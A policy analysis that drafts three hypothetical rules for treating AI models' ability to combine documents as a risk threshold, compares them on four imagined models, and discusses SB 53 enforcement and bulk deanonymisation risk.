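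Perplexity would be a poor measure of synthesis. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Models often combine facts much better when they can write out their reasoning, so two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly at synthesis. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A benchmark for synthesis would be easier to check if independent evaluators could run it.

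### Three draft rules

The three versions of the proposal are easier to compare as rules that a developer could adopt. The scores in them are invented.

A separate threshold might read:

> If a model scores at least 80% on a test of combining documents about harmless subjects, the developer must apply its safeguards against misuse before release, whatever the model's results in biology or cybersecurity.

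A rule that made synthesis a component of an existing threshold might read:

A model reaches the biological threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 did. The developer must test whether the model can give that help by combining documents that do not individually provide it. If it can, the safeguards must cover requests to combine documents in this way.

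An early warning might read:

> If a model scores at least five points higher on the document-combining test than the last fully tested model, the developer must complete full testing in every tracked domain before release. The score alone does not restrict any user.

The early warning compares each new model with the last fully tested one, so that several small gains can together trigger the rule. Suppose the last fully tested model scored 57%, and the next three models score 60%, 63% and 66%. Each is only three points better than the one before, so a comparison with the previous release would never trigger the rule. Measured from 57%, the model with 63% triggers it, and its score then becomes the new point of comparison. The developer will need a harder test once scores approach 100%.

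A developer could make any of these rules more or less binding by choosing which document to put it in. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish under it and, if they change it materially, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered. A rule in that framework would therefore have some legal force, but the damage to a company's reputation from breaking it might matter more. A rule that appeared only in a separate voluntary policy might not have even that legal force.

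### Testing the rules on four models

Four hypothetical models illustrate what each rule would catch. Each can do one thing in the table and nothing more worrying. The review article and the research report are about harmless subjects.

| What the model can do | Separate threshold | Component | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a review article explaining why forty studies disagree | Wrongly catches it | Leaves it alone | May require tests |
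| Search the web and write a deep-research report | Wrongly catches it | Leaves it alone | May require tests |
| Help a novice write an attack plan no better than search allows | Wrongly catches it if its general score is high | Leaves it alone, if "search" means search in 2021 | May require tests |
| Identify a million anonymous people cheaply | May catch it, with unsuitable safeguards | Misses it | May require tests that miss the danger |

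A separate threshold for synthesis works badly for review articles and research reports because it measures the skill that makes them good. Raising the required score would only delay the problem. The threshold also ignores what people could do without the model, so it can flag a model whose attack plans are no better than those people could write using a search engine.

The component rule gets these cases right because it depends on whether a system helps with a weapon. A deep-research agent that writes good market reports would not reach the threshold, but it rightly would if it also gave novices meaningful help in making a known weapon.

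The attack plan is a less clear case than it looks in the table. The component rule's baseline is fixed at 2021, so the rule might apply to a model whose plans anyone could now match with a free search engine. The developer could then compare the model with current search tools to decide which safeguards would help.

Another limit of the component rule is that it tests synthesis only in domains that somebody has already listed, so it would miss harms that arise elsewhere. For example, a model could be very good at bulk identification but no help at all with biology.

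An early warning wouldn't restrict any of the harmless models, although their developers might spend money on unnecessary tests. The model that identifies people might also set off the warning, since that task involves weighing many clues. But full testing covers only tracked domains, so evaluators could find nothing wrong in biology or cybersecurity and release the model. The system that Lermen and colleagues built also relied heavily on search, so a model with a mediocre score for synthesis might identify people well enough with a good search tool and never set off the warning.

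Bulk identification therefore needs its own rule. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if its model could correctly identify a given number of people out of a million, with at least 90% of its answers right, for less than $10 per person. The rule would also need a different standard of severity from OpenAI's.

Companies now deal with this kind of harm mostly through their usage policies. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its usage policy addresses other concerns. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that an update to the usage policy, taking effect in November 2026, appears to clarify the company's position on building surveillance systems with Claude. A ban on surveillance gives a company grounds to close an account once it notices the abuse. A capability threshold would also require the company to measure the ability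 before release and to have a way of noticing bulk use from the first day.
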